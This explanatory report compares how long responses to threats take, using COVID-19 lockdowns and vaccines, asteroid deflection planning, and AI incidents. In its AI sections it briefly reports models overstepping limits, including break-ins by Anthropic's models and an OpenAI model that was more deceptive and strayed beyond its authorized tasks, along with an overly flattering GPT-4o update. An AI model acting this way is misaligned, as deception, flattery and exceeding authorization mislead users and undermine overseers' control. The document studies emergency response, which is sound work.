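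### What an earlier lockdown would have saved

The United Kingdom's official COVID-19 inquiry estimated how a late decision affected the number of deaths. The government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on March 16, 2020, and ordered a lockdown on March 23. In November 2025 the inquiry reported that a lockdown one week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1, 2020, a reduction of 48%.

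The estimate comes from modeling. Knock, Whittles and colleagues published a matching result in 2021. They fitted a transmission model to English data on infections, hospital patients and deaths, then ran it again with the lockdown starting a week earlier. Deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% credible interval of 15,900 to 38,400. Even if the model's assumptions were correct, an earlier lockdown could therefore have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

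In the simplest version of such a model, deaths after a lockdown are proportional to the number of people infected when it begins. So if locking down a week earlier would have halved the deaths, infections must have roughly doubled during that week.

Critics dispute the inquiry's estimate. The statistician Simon Wood used the dates of deaths to reconstruct the probable dates of infection, and concluded that fatal infections were likely already falling before the lockdown. People had begun staying at home after the advice of March 16, or earlier. If Wood is right, issuing the legal order sooner would have saved fewer lives than the inquiry estimated. His reconstruction depends on how long people took to die after infection, while the inquiry's figure depends on how much of the change in behavior the model attributes to the lockdown.

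The July cutoff matters too, because some of the deaths might only have been postponed. People who avoided infection in the spring could still catch the virus in the autumn. But vaccines began to arrive in December, and doctors had by then learned to treat the disease better, so a postponed infection was less likely to kill.

The inquiry also found that a lockdown might have been shorter, or even unnecessary, if the government had introduced milder measures sooner. This conclusion is harder to test than the 23,000 figure, but it suggests that waiting may have made drastic restrictions unavoidable, even though ministers in early March treated it as a way to avoid them.

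### Asteroid thresholds agreed in advance

Astronomers and space agencies have tried to speed up the decision by making part of it in advance. The International Asteroid Warning Network and its counterpart for space missions, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, have agreed on thresholds for three actions.

| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify governments | Over 1% | Over 10 meters | Any |
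| Start planning on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 meters | Within 20 years |
| Start planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 meters | Within 50 years |

With 2024 YR4, the notification threshold worked as intended. The network sent its notification two days after the three risk centers' estimates of the impact probability crossed 1%, and no committee had to debate whether 1% was alarming. The probability never reached the threshold for planning on the ground. It was less clear whether the asteroid met the mission threshold, because nobody knew if it was larger or smaller than 50 meters.

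All three thresholds trigger cheap actions. An asteroid with a 1% chance of impact will miss 99 times out of 100, and governments can accept that many false alarms when the response is a letter or a planning meeting. Building a spacecraft or evacuating a city requires a separate decision, and the thresholds don't specify a probability for it.

In April 2024, NASA held an exercise to test how officials would decide on a response to an asteroid threat. Officials from American agencies and other countries considered an invented asteroid with a 72% chance of hitting the Earth on July 12, 2038, a little over 14 years later. It could be anywhere from about 60 to 800 meters across, and telescopes would be unable to observe it for seven months because it was about to pass behind the Sun. The officials could wait for new observations, start work on a spacecraft to fly past the asteroid, or build a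 more capable one to travel alongside it.

The asteroid exceeded every threshold in the table by a wide margin. Many participants wanted a spacecraft as soon as possible but doubted that anyone would pay for it before the risk was more certain. One said that Congress would tell them to wait. A seven-month wait would have taken up only about 4% of the 14 years, so it might have done little harm, but the officials had no agreed way of judging that. The exercise also showed that they did not clearly understand who would make the decision or how much risk governments would accept.

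### Who decides about a dangerous AI system

There are fewer agreed thresholds for responding to AI emergencies than to asteroid threats. RAND, an American research organization, reported in 2025 that governments and companies lacked common triggers for an emergency response to a loss of control over an AI system. Without them, officials would have to decide during an incident both whether it was an emergency and how to respond.

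The Institute for Security and Technology's scale from level 0 to level 5 could provide escalation criteria. To work as a trigger, each level would also need a named recipient and an action, as the asteroid thresholds have. Moving from level 1 to level 2 does not speed up a decision if nobody has agreed what to do at level 2. The early actions could be small, such as preserving logs or warning other developers, so that a false alarm would do little harm.

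Lawmakers have so far focused on reporting. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets reporting deadlines according to the harm.

| Serious incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Major disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

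California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A New York law signed in December 2025 sets a limit of 72 hours.

These deadlines start when the company learns of an incident. Anthropic discovered the break-ins by its models on July 24, so a five-day limit would have required a report by July 29, some three months after the first break-in. Even if an authority receives a report on the second day, the reporting rules set no time limit for it to decide what to do.

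In the most visible decision of 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on September 28. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

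OpenAI could decide quickly because it had set the standard, run the tests and controlled the release. It did not need funding from a legislature or agreement from a committee. But it could also have changed the standard, and its decision did not bind any other developer whose model produced the same results. Canceling a release also does not necessarily stop a company from using the model internally, where the model could still act outside its limits.

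## Building and fielding the response

Implementation lasts until the response is working. A spacecraft on its way to an asteroid has not yet changed the asteroid's path, and an approved vaccine protects people only after they receive it and their immune systems have had time to respond. In the main trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, the vaccinated group began to have fewer cases than the placebo group about 12 days after the first dose.

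### Reaching an asteroid

In NASA's 2024 exercise, planners had to work out how soon spacecraft could reach the fictional asteroid that might hit the Earth in July 2038. According to the briefing from CNEOS, NASA's center for near-Earth object studies, a spacecraft that flies past an asteroid typically takes three years from the start of building to launch. A rendezvous spacecraft, which matches the asteroid's speed and stays beside it, is more complex and takes five years. Nobody knows how far engineers could shorten these times in an emergency.

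The spacecraft then has to reach its target. Good opportunities to reach this asteroid came only about every two and a half years, when it passed near Earth's orbit. The planners assumed work would start in April 2024.

| Spacecraft | Launch | Arrival | Years from start to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyby, already built | August 2024 | January 2026 | 1.8 |
| Flyby, rushed | November 2025 | July 2027 | 3.3 |
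| Flyby, normal schedule | September 2027 | July 2028 | 4.3 |
| Rendezvous, normal schedule | July 2029 | December 2032 | 8.7 |

A finished flyby spacecraft could have launched 37 months earlier than one on the normal schedule, but it would have arrived only 30 months earlier because its route took longer.

A spacecraft that rams the asteroid delivers its whole push on arrival, while an ion-beam spacecraft pushes for years by directing its exhaust at the asteroid. In CNEOS's summary of the options, every ion-beam deflection ends in April 2036, so a later arrival leaves less time to push. For an asteroid of medium mass, the planners estimated that three launches would be enough if the spacecraft arrived in May 2028, but that 11 would be needed if they arrived in December 2032. The later schedule allows about five years for building, three and a half for cruising and over three for pushing,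 then two years for the asteroid to drift off course.

### How hard to push

The earlier a push comes, the smaller it can be. *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (2016) gives an approximate formula for a push along the asteroid's direction of travel:

shift ≈ 3 × change in speed × time remaining.

The factor of three comes from the change in the asteroid's orbital period. On a roughly circular orbit, an asteroid that gains one part in a million in speed moves to an orbit about two parts in a million larger, which takes three parts in a million longer to complete. Speeding the asteroid up therefore makes it arrive late, and the delay grows with every orbit.

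The Earth's radius is about 6,370 kilometers, and a year has about 31.6 million seconds. To shift an asteroid by one Earth radius, engineers need

change in speed ≈ 7 centimeters per second ÷ years remaining.

Shifting an asteroid by one Earth radius requires a velocity change of 0.7 centimeters per second with ten years left, or 7 centimeters per second with one year left. The larger change would take ten times as much spacecraft mass at the same collision speed. One Earth radius is the minimum shift for an asteroid aimed at the Earth's center. Planners would want a larger one because the Earth's gravity widens the target, by about 30% in the case of 2024 YR4.

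The rule fails when little time remains. An asteroid sped up on a circular orbit stays ahead of where it would have been for about the first fifth of a revolution, then falls behind. *Optimal impact strategies for asteroid deflection* (2011) found that with a short lead time the best push is roughly at right angles to the asteroid's motion. ESA's *Mission Analysis* also limits its deflection formula to long lead times, and adds that a push has more effect when the asteroid is close to the Sun and moving fastest.

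The push needed also depends on the asteroid's orbit. Lu (2019), in *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids*, reports that some asteroids need about ten times more or ten times less of a push than others with the same time left. The difference is far greater if the asteroid passes close to the Earth before the orbit on which it would hit, because the Earth's gravity magnifies any earlier shift in its path. Astronomers once thought that Apophis might hit in 2036, after its close pass in 2029. According to *Threat Mitigation*, deflecting it after that pass would have required changing its velocity by about 5 centimeters per second, compared with a hundred-thousandth of that before 2020.

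### DART

NASA's DART mission was the first test of deflection on a real asteroid. NASA approved its preliminary design in June 2017 and its final design and construction in August 2018. DART launched on November 24, 2021, and struck Dimorphos, a 151-meter asteroid that orbits a larger one, on September 26, 2022 (ESA, *10 asteroid mysteries that Hera will explore*). Two weeks later, NASA confirmed that Dimorphos was completing its orbit 32 minutes faster.

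NASA and its contractors took 53 months from the first of those approvals to launch, and ten more to reach the target. They took 39 months from the second approval to launch, close to the usual three years for a flyby. They weren't working in an emergency, but they had a well-studied target and a design that engineers had been developing for years.

DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 0.27 centimeters per second. By the rule of thumb, the same change in speed would take about 25 years to shift an asteroid heading for the Earth by one Earth radius. An asteroid half as wide has an eighth of the mass, so the same collision would change its speed by about 2.2 centimeters per second, and the shift would take about three years. But a smaller asteroid is easier to break apart by accident, and large pieces could still hit the Earth.

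Debris thrown off the surface added to DART's push, and the amount of debris depends on what an asteroid is made of. ESA's Hera spacecraft was due to reach Dimorphos in November 2026, more than four years after the collision, to examine the damage. Engineers could use the deflection result within weeks, but they have had to wait much longer for the measurements that would help them predict the result of another deflection.

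### Spacecraft kept ready

Building the spacecraft before anyone finds a threat would leave little construction to do after detection. In December 2016, scientists from NASA and the Los Alamos National Laboratory called for building an interceptor, storing it and testing it periodically. One of them, Joseph Nuth, told Aerospace America that the interceptor might cost $250 million to $300 million, and a smaller scout about $125 million. NASA had no funding for either. Nuth added that launching an interceptor without international backing would violate several treaties. The philosopher Joel Marks later argued that planetary defense had become a research program, and that governments should always keep hardware ready to launch.

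A government could also prepare only the parts that take longest. *Fast Development of Kinetic Impactor for Short-Warning Asteroid Deflection (FastKD)* (Falke, 2020) describes an Airbus study for ESA on turning a commercial communications satellite into an interceptor. The interceptor could be ready to launch in six months, but only if engineers had already built and tested a module with the cameras, navigation and other equipment that such a satellite lacks. Without the module, they would have to collect suitable hardware from European factories and would need 12 to 18 months to be ready, but the upfront cost would be much lower.

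Testing is a large part of the normal schedule and can take over six months by itself. In Falke's six-month plan, engineers check that the electronics work and that the spacecraft can survive the launch, but they don't test the complete spacecraft in a vacuum. Falke considers skipping that test acceptable because they would have tested the module beforehand. A finished interceptor in storage might launch even sooner, since engineers wouldn't have to join two machines that different teams had designed for different purposes.

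*Past and Future Comet Missions* (2022) lists the drawbacks of storing a spacecraft until it is needed. Engineers have to design it without knowing its target, its technology becomes outdated, and a small team has to stay on for years with little to do. Its parts also degrade if it waits in space. In *A Mission to Demonstrate Rapid-Response Flyby Reconnaissance for Planetary Defense*, Chabot, Atchison and colleagues (2025) calculated routes to a simulated population of threatening asteroids and concluded that one spacecraft waiting in space could not reach 90% of them. A spacecraft stored on the ground can use a rocket to set off in the right direction.

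Even with a rocket available, Chabot and colleagues allow up to two and a half years of flight and flyby speeds of up to 25 kilometers per second. At the top speed, a spacecraft travels the width of a 50-meter asteroid in two thousandths of a second, so its cameras have very little time to photograph the asteroid up close.

The case for storage depends on how often anyone would use the spacecraft. Chabot and colleagues estimate that a 50-meter object hits the Earth about once in a thousand years. If a $125 million scout lasted 15 years in storage, governments would spend roughly $8 billion on replacements between such impacts. But they would also want to send scouts to asteroids that looked threatening but turned out to miss. Apophis and 2024 YR4 passed a 1% chance of impact about twenty years apart, although observers dismissed the danger from Apophis in days.

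As of late 2026, space agencies and companies are still developing this capability. Ramses, ESA's mission to the asteroid Apophis, is under construction and must launch in spring 2028 to arrive before Apophis passes the Earth on April 13, 2029. "Ramses is a mission that literally cannot be late," its manager, Paolo Martino, says in ESA's *Backbone of Ramses asteroid mission stands tall* (2026). To save time, engineers are reusing parts of Hera's design and assembling the two halves of the spacecraft in parallel, in Germany and Italy. They have less than two years to develop, assemble and test it before its ten-month flight to the asteroid.

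Ramses should arrive three and a half years after construction began. ESA considers that too slow for some real threats, according to *ESA seeks novel concepts for a fast asteroid reconnaissance mission* (2026), and in July it asked for designs that engineers could build in months for well under €100 million. It plans to fund up to five early studies. Spider's Web's *Europa chce sondy na czarną godzinę. Ma nas uratować* (2026) reports that ESA wants a demonstration spacecraft by 2030.

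Other proposals rely on small or used spacecraft. *The START mission* (2026) describes a 300-kilogram spacecraft that would share a commercial launch and pass seven kilometers from Apophis in 2029. The company Advanced Space (2026) says its design could respond within weeks to months of a request, but it bases that claim on its own feasibility study and hopes to sell the service. *Overview of Hayabusa2 extended mission's flyby of Near-Earth Asteroid (98943) Torifune* (2026) explains that Japan's Hayabusa2 team planned the flyby partly to test whether a ten-year-old spacecraft could carry out such a mission. Rerouting a spacecraft avoids the need to build one, but CNEOS warns that a spacecraft designed for another purpose is more likely to miss the measurements that planners need.

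### COVID-19 vaccines

The first COVID-19 vaccine to win authorization after a large efficacy trial came from Pfizer and BioNTech.

| Step | Date | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | January 11, 2020 | 0 |
| First trial dose | April 23 | 103 |
| Large trial begins | July 27 | 198 |
| First efficacy result | November 9 | 303 |
| The United Kingdom authorizes the vaccine | December 2 | 326 |
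| First dose outside a trial | December 8 | 332 |
| Half the world's people have had a dose of some COVID-19 vaccine | Early November 2021 | About 660 |

Half the world was still unvaccinated eleven months after the authorization, so distribution took about as long as development. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in twenty had received a dose by then. A faster trial would have helped those countries much less than higher priority for deliveries.

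Moderna gave the first trial dose of its Covid-19 vaccine on March 16, 2020, 38 days before BioNTech. But that lead was gone by July 27, when both vaccines entered large trials, and the United States authorized Moderna's vaccine a week after Pfizer and BioNTech's.

Developers saved time by doing several steps at once. Pfizer combined the middle and late stages of testing in one trial, companies made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as they came in. Researchers had also learned from earlier work on a related coronavirus how to keep the spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine.

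Making doses before trials finish is financially risky, because the doses are worthless if the vaccine fails. The US government took on most of that risk for Moderna, providing almost $1 billion for development and $1.5 billion for the first 100 million doses. Pfizer declined American development money and risked its own, while Germany promised its partner BioNTech up to €375 million. The US government also placed a $1.95 billion order with Pfizer, but would pay for doses only if the vaccine was authorized.

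Vaccine developers had to wait for trial evidence no matter how much money they had. Pfizer's first result relied on 94 cases of COVID-19 among more than 43,000 participants, and the company had to wait for those people to fall ill. American regulators also wanted at least half the participants to be followed for two months after their second dose, which came three weeks after the first.

### The 100 Days Mission

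In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, proposed having a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. The G7 governments backed this goal, known as the 100 Days Mission. The large COVID-19 trial alone took more than 100 days to produce a result, so meeting the goal requires changing the process as well as working faster.

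| Step | Pfizer and BioNTech in 2020 | How developers could save time |
|---|---|---|
| Genome to first trial dose | 103 days | Adapt a prototype vaccine for a related virus |
| First dose to large trial | 95 days | Use safety and dosing data from earlier trials of the prototype |
| Large trial to first result | 105 days | Authorize limited use on immune responses and early safety data, then measure protection during the rollout |
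| First result to authorization | 23 days | Agree on the evidence with regulators in advance |

Factories would have to prepare during all four steps. Authorizing a vaccine based on immune responses is the hardest change to justify, because it works only if scientists know which responses predict protection, and they may not know that for an unfamiliar virus.

One part of the plan progressed in 2025. Uganda declared an Ebola outbreak on January 30, and researchers were able to start vaccinating people in a trial four days later because doses left over from preparations after the 2022 outbreak were already in the country. The outbreak had only 14 cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked. Another part of the plan suffered a setback in August, when the US health department canceled 22 projects worth almost $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna had made.

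The 2026 epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus, has been a harder test. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared the outbreak on May 15, according to Xinhua's *First volunteer vaccinated in world's first Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial* (2026). Oxford researchers gave the first dose of a purpose-built vaccine 70 days later, on July 24. They took eight weeks to go from concept to clinic, so they must have begun about two weeks after the declaration. New Vision's *First person vaccinated during trial of new Ebola jab* (2026) reports that the vaccine uses the same technology as AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, and that technology probably explains much of the speed.

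No vaccine had been approved by day 100, August 23. A trial of whether vaccines prevent the disease gave its first dose on October 26, day 164, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). It started with Ervebo, an existing vaccine against the better-known virus. Ervebo needed no development, so the delay must have come from other work, such as deciding whether it was worth testing against a different virus and setting up the trial.

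The Oxford vaccine joined that trial only on November 30, day 199, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). Researchers had taken 56 days to go from a concept to the first volunteer and another 129 to reach an efficacy trial, so faster laboratory work would have saved little of the total.

The epidemic kept growing in the meantime. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported more than 7,200 confirmed cases by September 13, and by November 30 there were over 12,100. That is an average of more than 60 new cases a day. A vaccine could not have prevented all of these cases, and nobody yet knows whether either candidate works.

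Officials are also considering help from the armed forces. In August 2026, the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) announced a report with CEPI and RAND Europe on how defense and health agencies could work together on the mission.

### Measures that can start within days

Health officials can use other measures, such as testing, while they wait for a vaccine. The World Health Organization published instructions for a COVID-19 laboratory test on January 13, 2020, two days after the virus's genome was published. South Korea authorized its first commercial test kit on February 4. The US government authorized its own test the same day, but many state laboratories found that their kits gave unreliable results. Most state laboratories could not start testing until the end of the month, more than three weeks after the test was authorized.

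People can start distancing the day a government asks them to, because nothing has to be manufactured or tested first. New infections can fall within days, but deaths take longer to fall. In the United Kingdom, daily deaths peaked on April 8, 2020, 16 days after the lockdown began, because most of those who died that day had caught the virus weeks earlier. Officials who looked only at deaths could have thought for two weeks that the lockdown had failed.

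Testing and distancing can prevent many infections while researchers develop a vaccine. But unlike vaccination, which leaves people with some lasting protection, these measures work only while people keep doing them. A government that can sustain testing and distancing for only two months will need another response if the vaccine isn't ready by then.

### Responses to dangerous AI systems

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can replace it in about a day. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too flattering and too quick to agree with users. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The full rollback took about 24 hours, partly because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. Some testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior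 was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because its other tests looked good.

The rollback was fast because OpenAI still had the earlier model and controlled every copy of the new one. A developer loses that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model and share copies. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on public file-sharing networks about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take them down, but it could not delete them from other people's computers.

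A model can't be recalled once its weights are public. If someone later finds a dangerous ability, the remaining responses are to protect whatever the model could attack or to stop the people misusing it. A software company might fix a known flaw in days, but its customers could take months to install the fix.

New laws take years. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI by the risks of each use and sets the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

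| Step | Date | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 0 |
| Negotiators agree on its main terms | December 2023 | 2.6 |
| It enters into force | August 2024 | 3.3 |
| Bans on certain uses apply | February 2025 | 3.8 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4.3 |
| Duties for most high-risk uses apply | December 2027 | 6.6 |
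| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | August 2028 | 7.3 |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review. One reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The response was therefore still incomplete after the law passed, with companies waiting for detailed instructions on how to follow it.

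ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the EU's AI Act was proposed. The original proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, so negotiators had to add them. A regulator with existing powers can act much sooner. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, enforcing a privacy law that had applied since 2018, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day.

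### What sets the length

Physics and biology set a minimum time for some responses. A space agency may have to wait for a launch window that depends on the motion of the planets, and a vaccinated person's immune system takes days to respond. Extra money can shorten some waits slightly, for example by buying a more powerful rocket, but the remaining wait is the same for rich and poor countries.

Money helps more with manufacturing, if it is spent early enough. A second vaccine factory can double production once it is running, but it cannot help produce the first doses if construction starts after the vaccine is authorized.

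More money can shorten some tests by paying for more participants. Suppose a vaccine trial needs 100 cases of a disease, and one participant in a thousand falls ill each week. With 20,000 participants, researchers wait five weeks, and with 40,000 they wait two and a half. A larger trial would not shorten a requirement to watch people for two months after their last dose. Regulators could relax that requirement in an emergency, but they would learn about some side effects later.

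Legal work can take longer than any other step when officials need a new law, as with the AI Act, but it can take almost no time when they already have the power to act. Preparation also shortens the time needed to use hardware. Crews can launch silo missiles within minutes of an order because the government has already built the missiles, trained the crews and decided who can give the order. A company could keep an old AI model available and practice rolling back to it for far less than a government spends on missiles, but it has to do both before it releases the new model.

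## When phases overlap or depend on each other

The time needed equals the sum of the four phases only if each phase starts when the previous one finishes. People facing a deadline often start the next phase early, so a response can be ready sooner than that sum suggests. In 2020, vaccine makers produced doses before trials had shown that the vaccines worked. A space agency can likewise start building a spacecraft before astronomers know whether an asteroid will hit Earth.

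### The longest chain of steps

Project managers calculate overlapping schedules with the critical path method, which the companies DuPont and Remington Rand developed in the late 1950s. They list every step and note which other steps have to finish before it can start. Then

earliest finish of a step = its own length + the latest finish among the steps it depends on.

The response is ready when its last step finishes, and that date depends on the longest chain of dependent steps. Managers call this chain the critical path.

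In the earlier invented example, a threat left 100 days, and the phases took 30, 20, 25 and 40 days, so the response was 15 days late. Suppose half of the implementation, such as buying equipment, can start as soon as someone raises the alarm, while the other half has to wait for the decision.

| Chain | Steps | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Through the decision | Detection 30, characterization 20, decision 25, final work 20 | 95 days |
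| Through the preparation | Detection 30, preparation 20, final work 20 | 70 days |

The response is now ready on day 95, five days early, although nobody has worked any faster. The preparation could take 25 days longer without delaying the response, so paying to speed it up would not help. If it took 55 days instead of 20, its chain would be 105 days long and the response would be five days late. A faster decision would not make the response ready any sooner in that case. When phases overlap, only a phase on the critical path can be the binding phase.

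If two parallel, independent chains must both finish on time and each has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that both succeed is 64%. A planner who checks only the longest chain will therefore overestimate the chance of finishing on time if another is almost as long.

### Deflecting 2024 YR4 away from the Moon

In September 2025, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues compared missions that could stop asteroid 2024 YR4 from hitting the Moon on December 22, 2032 (*Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*). Astronomers had already ruled out an impact on the Earth, but the chance of a lunar impact was still about 4%. Debris from the Moon could have raised the number of tiny particles in low Earth orbit to as much as 1,000 times the normal level for a few days, endangering astronauts and satellites.

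The predicted positions that would lead to a lunar impact formed a line 2,628 kilometers long, so an asteroid heading for the middle would have to move 1,314 kilometers to miss. In November 2028, when 2024 YR4 would be closest to the Sun, changing its speed by 0.11 centimeters per second would have been enough. Fifty days before the impact, the same shift would have required a change of 155 centimeters per second, about 1,400 times as much. To ram the asteroid when the smaller change would be enough, a spacecraft had to launch by July 2028. After October 2028, deflection would have taken dozens of such spacecraft.

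The push also had to be gentle enough to keep the asteroid whole. Barbee and colleagues use a rule of thumb based on the asteroid's escape velocity, the speed loose material needs to escape its gravity. A push of up to a tenth of that speed should leave the asteroid in one piece, and a push of at least ten times that speed should break it into small, widely scattered fragments. A push between those limits could leave large pieces on a dangerous path.

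| Possible asteroid | Diameter | Mass | Largest safe push | Smallest push that breaks it up reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 42 m | 51,000 tonnes | 0.18 cm/s | 18 cm/s |
| Median | 58 m | 247,000 tonnes | 0.34 cm/s | 34 cm/s |
| Heavy | 75 m | 711,000 tonnes | 0.50 cm/s | 50 cm/s |

The heavy asteroid has 14 times the mass of the light one. This range is wider than the factor of about two from Webb's size measurement because it covers 99.7% of the possibilities rather than one standard deviation, and includes uncertainty about density.

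The study found that if the asteroid was heavy, a 72-kilogram spacecraft arriving at 9.9 kilometers per second in November 2028 could achieve most of the deflections that might be needed. If the asteroid turned out to be light, the same spacecraft would change the asteroid's speed by about 2.8 centimeters per second, assuming that debris from the impact doubled the push. That is 15 times the safe limit but far too little for a clean breakup.

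Engineers therefore needed a better estimate of the mass before they could design the impactor. A scout flying past could have narrowed the range by measuring the asteroid's size and showing whether it was mostly rock or metal, although Chabot and colleagues note that a flyby can't measure the mass of a 50-meter object directly. But Barbee and colleagues thought it would be difficult to have an impactor ready by mid-2028 even if work began at once, so there was no time to build and fly a scout first. They concluded that deflection by impact was impractical.

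Further analysis of existing observations could have reduced the uncertainty about 2024 YR4's size, but not its density. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) used Webb's images from March 2025 to estimate a diameter of 60.8 meters, with a margin of less than four meters either way. The paper appeared only 22 months before the July 2028 launch deadline.

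Breaking up the asteroid was still possible because the push only had to change its speed by at least 50 centimeters per second. An 8.9-tonne spacecraft arriving at 24.7 kilometers per second would change the speed of the heavy asteroid by about 62 centimeters per second. A lighter asteroid's speed would change more than necessary, which would only scatter the fragments faster. Engineers could therefore design the spacecraft without waiting for a scout.

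Extra power could also make up for missing information if a nuclear device were exploded near the asteroid. A 334-kiloton device could break up even the heaviest version considered, but it would have to explode 12 meters from the surface, leaving almost no margin for error. A one-megaton device could do it from 85 meters.

Some missions still depended on a measurement. An impactor launched in January 2031 would have arrived about seven months earlier than the 8.9-tonne one, giving the debris more time to disperse. But it could break up the asteroid only if the mass was in the lower three-quarters of the estimates, so officials would have wanted a scout's results before relying on it.

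### One schedule in sequence and one with overlap

In the first of the study's three proposed campaigns, engineers would start work on a scout and a large impactor together in late 2025. The table compares this plan with an invented schedule in which each step waits for the previous one. The steps take roughly as long as in the campaign, with three years to build the scout, half a year for its flight and 4.5 years to build the impactor.

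| Step | In strict sequence | First campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Ground telescopes can confirm the threat | June 2028 | June 2028 |
| Engineers start on the scout | June 2028 | Late 2025 |
| The scout launches | Mid-2031 | December 2028 |
| The scout reaches the asteroid | End of 2031 | June 2029 |
| Engineers start on the impactor | End of 2031 | Late 2025 |
| The impactor is ready to launch | Mid-2036 | April 2030 |
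| The impactor breaks up the asteroid | Too late | August 2032 |

If the phases ran in strict sequence, the impactor would be ready about three and a half years after the asteroid could have hit the Moon. Even if engineers built it in three years, the low end of the usual range for interplanetary spacecraft, it would not be ready until the end of 2034.

The campaign saves time by starting construction before anyone has confirmed the threat and by building the impactor before the scout has returned its results. Because the impactor takes 4.5 years to build, neither change alone would have saved enough time. If engineers had started both spacecraft in June 2028, the impactor would have been ready at the end of 2032, about eight months after the last good launch date, in April 2032. If they had started the scout in 2025 but waited for its results before starting the impactor, the impactor would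 have been ready at the end of 2033.

The first of those results is less firm than the second, because the 4.5 years were the time available before the chosen launch date, not the minimum time needed for the job. June 2028 to April 2032 is 46 months, so a fast team might have been able to wait for confirmation if it did not also wait for the scout.

Building the impactor and flying it to the asteroid is the campaign's critical path and takes about 2.3 years. The scout's data would arrive ten months before the impactor's launch, in time for some adjustments. If the scout were a year late, the impactor could still launch, because its design already allowed for the full range of masses the asteroid might have. A backup impactor could launch in April 2032, but the first would not reach the asteroid until August, so officials would have to send the backup without knowing whether they needed it.

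### The price of overlap

On March 5, 2026, NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact, so neither spacecraft turned out to be necessary. Any work on the impactor would have lost its purpose. A scout could still have been useful for science and tested a fast response, and Barbee and colleagues had suggested flying one even if the threat disappeared.

This is the price of overlap. People who start before the evidence is complete will spend money and effort on threats that vanish. With a 4% chance of impact, 24 out of 25 such asteroids would miss. Suppose that waiting would make the response impossible and that an early start would guarantee success. Starting early is then worthwhile if

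chance of impact × (harm prevented − cost of finishing) > cost of the work done before the answer arrives.

At 4%, the harm prevented has to exceed the cost of finishing by at least 25 times the cost of the early work. If the early work would cost $200 million, for example, the difference would have to be at least $5 billion. A response that might fail would need to prevent even more harm.

The cost of starting a mission before knowing whether an asteroid will hit depends heavily on when the answer arrives. In *Overall Results of the SMPAG Work Package on Mission Scenarios*, Cano, Barbee and colleagues (2025) divide a space mission into design phases and more expensive building phases, and allow one year of design and two of building for a flyby scout. If the 2024 YR4 campaign had begun in October 2025, the all-clear would have come five months later, with the scout still in design. If Webb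 had failed to find the asteroid, the answer would probably have come in June 2028, when the scout would have been six months from launch and the impactor more than halfway through development.

Planners could not have counted on observing asteroid 2024 YR4 as early as February 2026. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026), many people had assumed nobody would see it again until 2028, before astronomers found two narrow opportunities for Webb to observe it that month. In *Enabling early decision making for a possible lunar impact in 2032* (Rivkin, de Wit and colleagues, 2025), the astronomers requesting the telescope time estimated an 80% chance that the observations would reduce the impact probability below 1%, and a 5% chance that they would raise it above 30%. The observations needed only hours of telescope time and would inform a decision about construction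 that would take years.

The third campaign in the 2024 YR4 study used that opportunity. It omitted the flyby scout and replaced the impactor with a nuclear device launching in December 2030, eight months later. Officials might therefore have been able to wait for Webb's result before starting to build any spacecraft. As it turned out, they would have spent almost nothing on construction, but they would have had to accept a nuclear mission if the threat had proved real.

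Astronomers might have been able to rule out a lunar impact with even less effort by using images already in an archive. If the possible 2016 images of the asteroid reported in *2024 YR4* are genuine, they put its closest approach at 22,001 ± 49 kilometers from the Moon's center. De Wit and colleagues calculated 22,900 ± 800 kilometers from the Webb observations, which agrees fairly well and would also have ruled out an impact.

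Smaller asteroids may leave officials uncertain for longer because they fade from view sooner. De Wit and colleagues simulated a 10-meter asteroid on the same orbit as 2024 YR4. Ground-based telescopes would have lost sight of it in early February 2025, while its chance of hitting Earth was still above 1%. Webb could have followed it into March and ruled out an impact.

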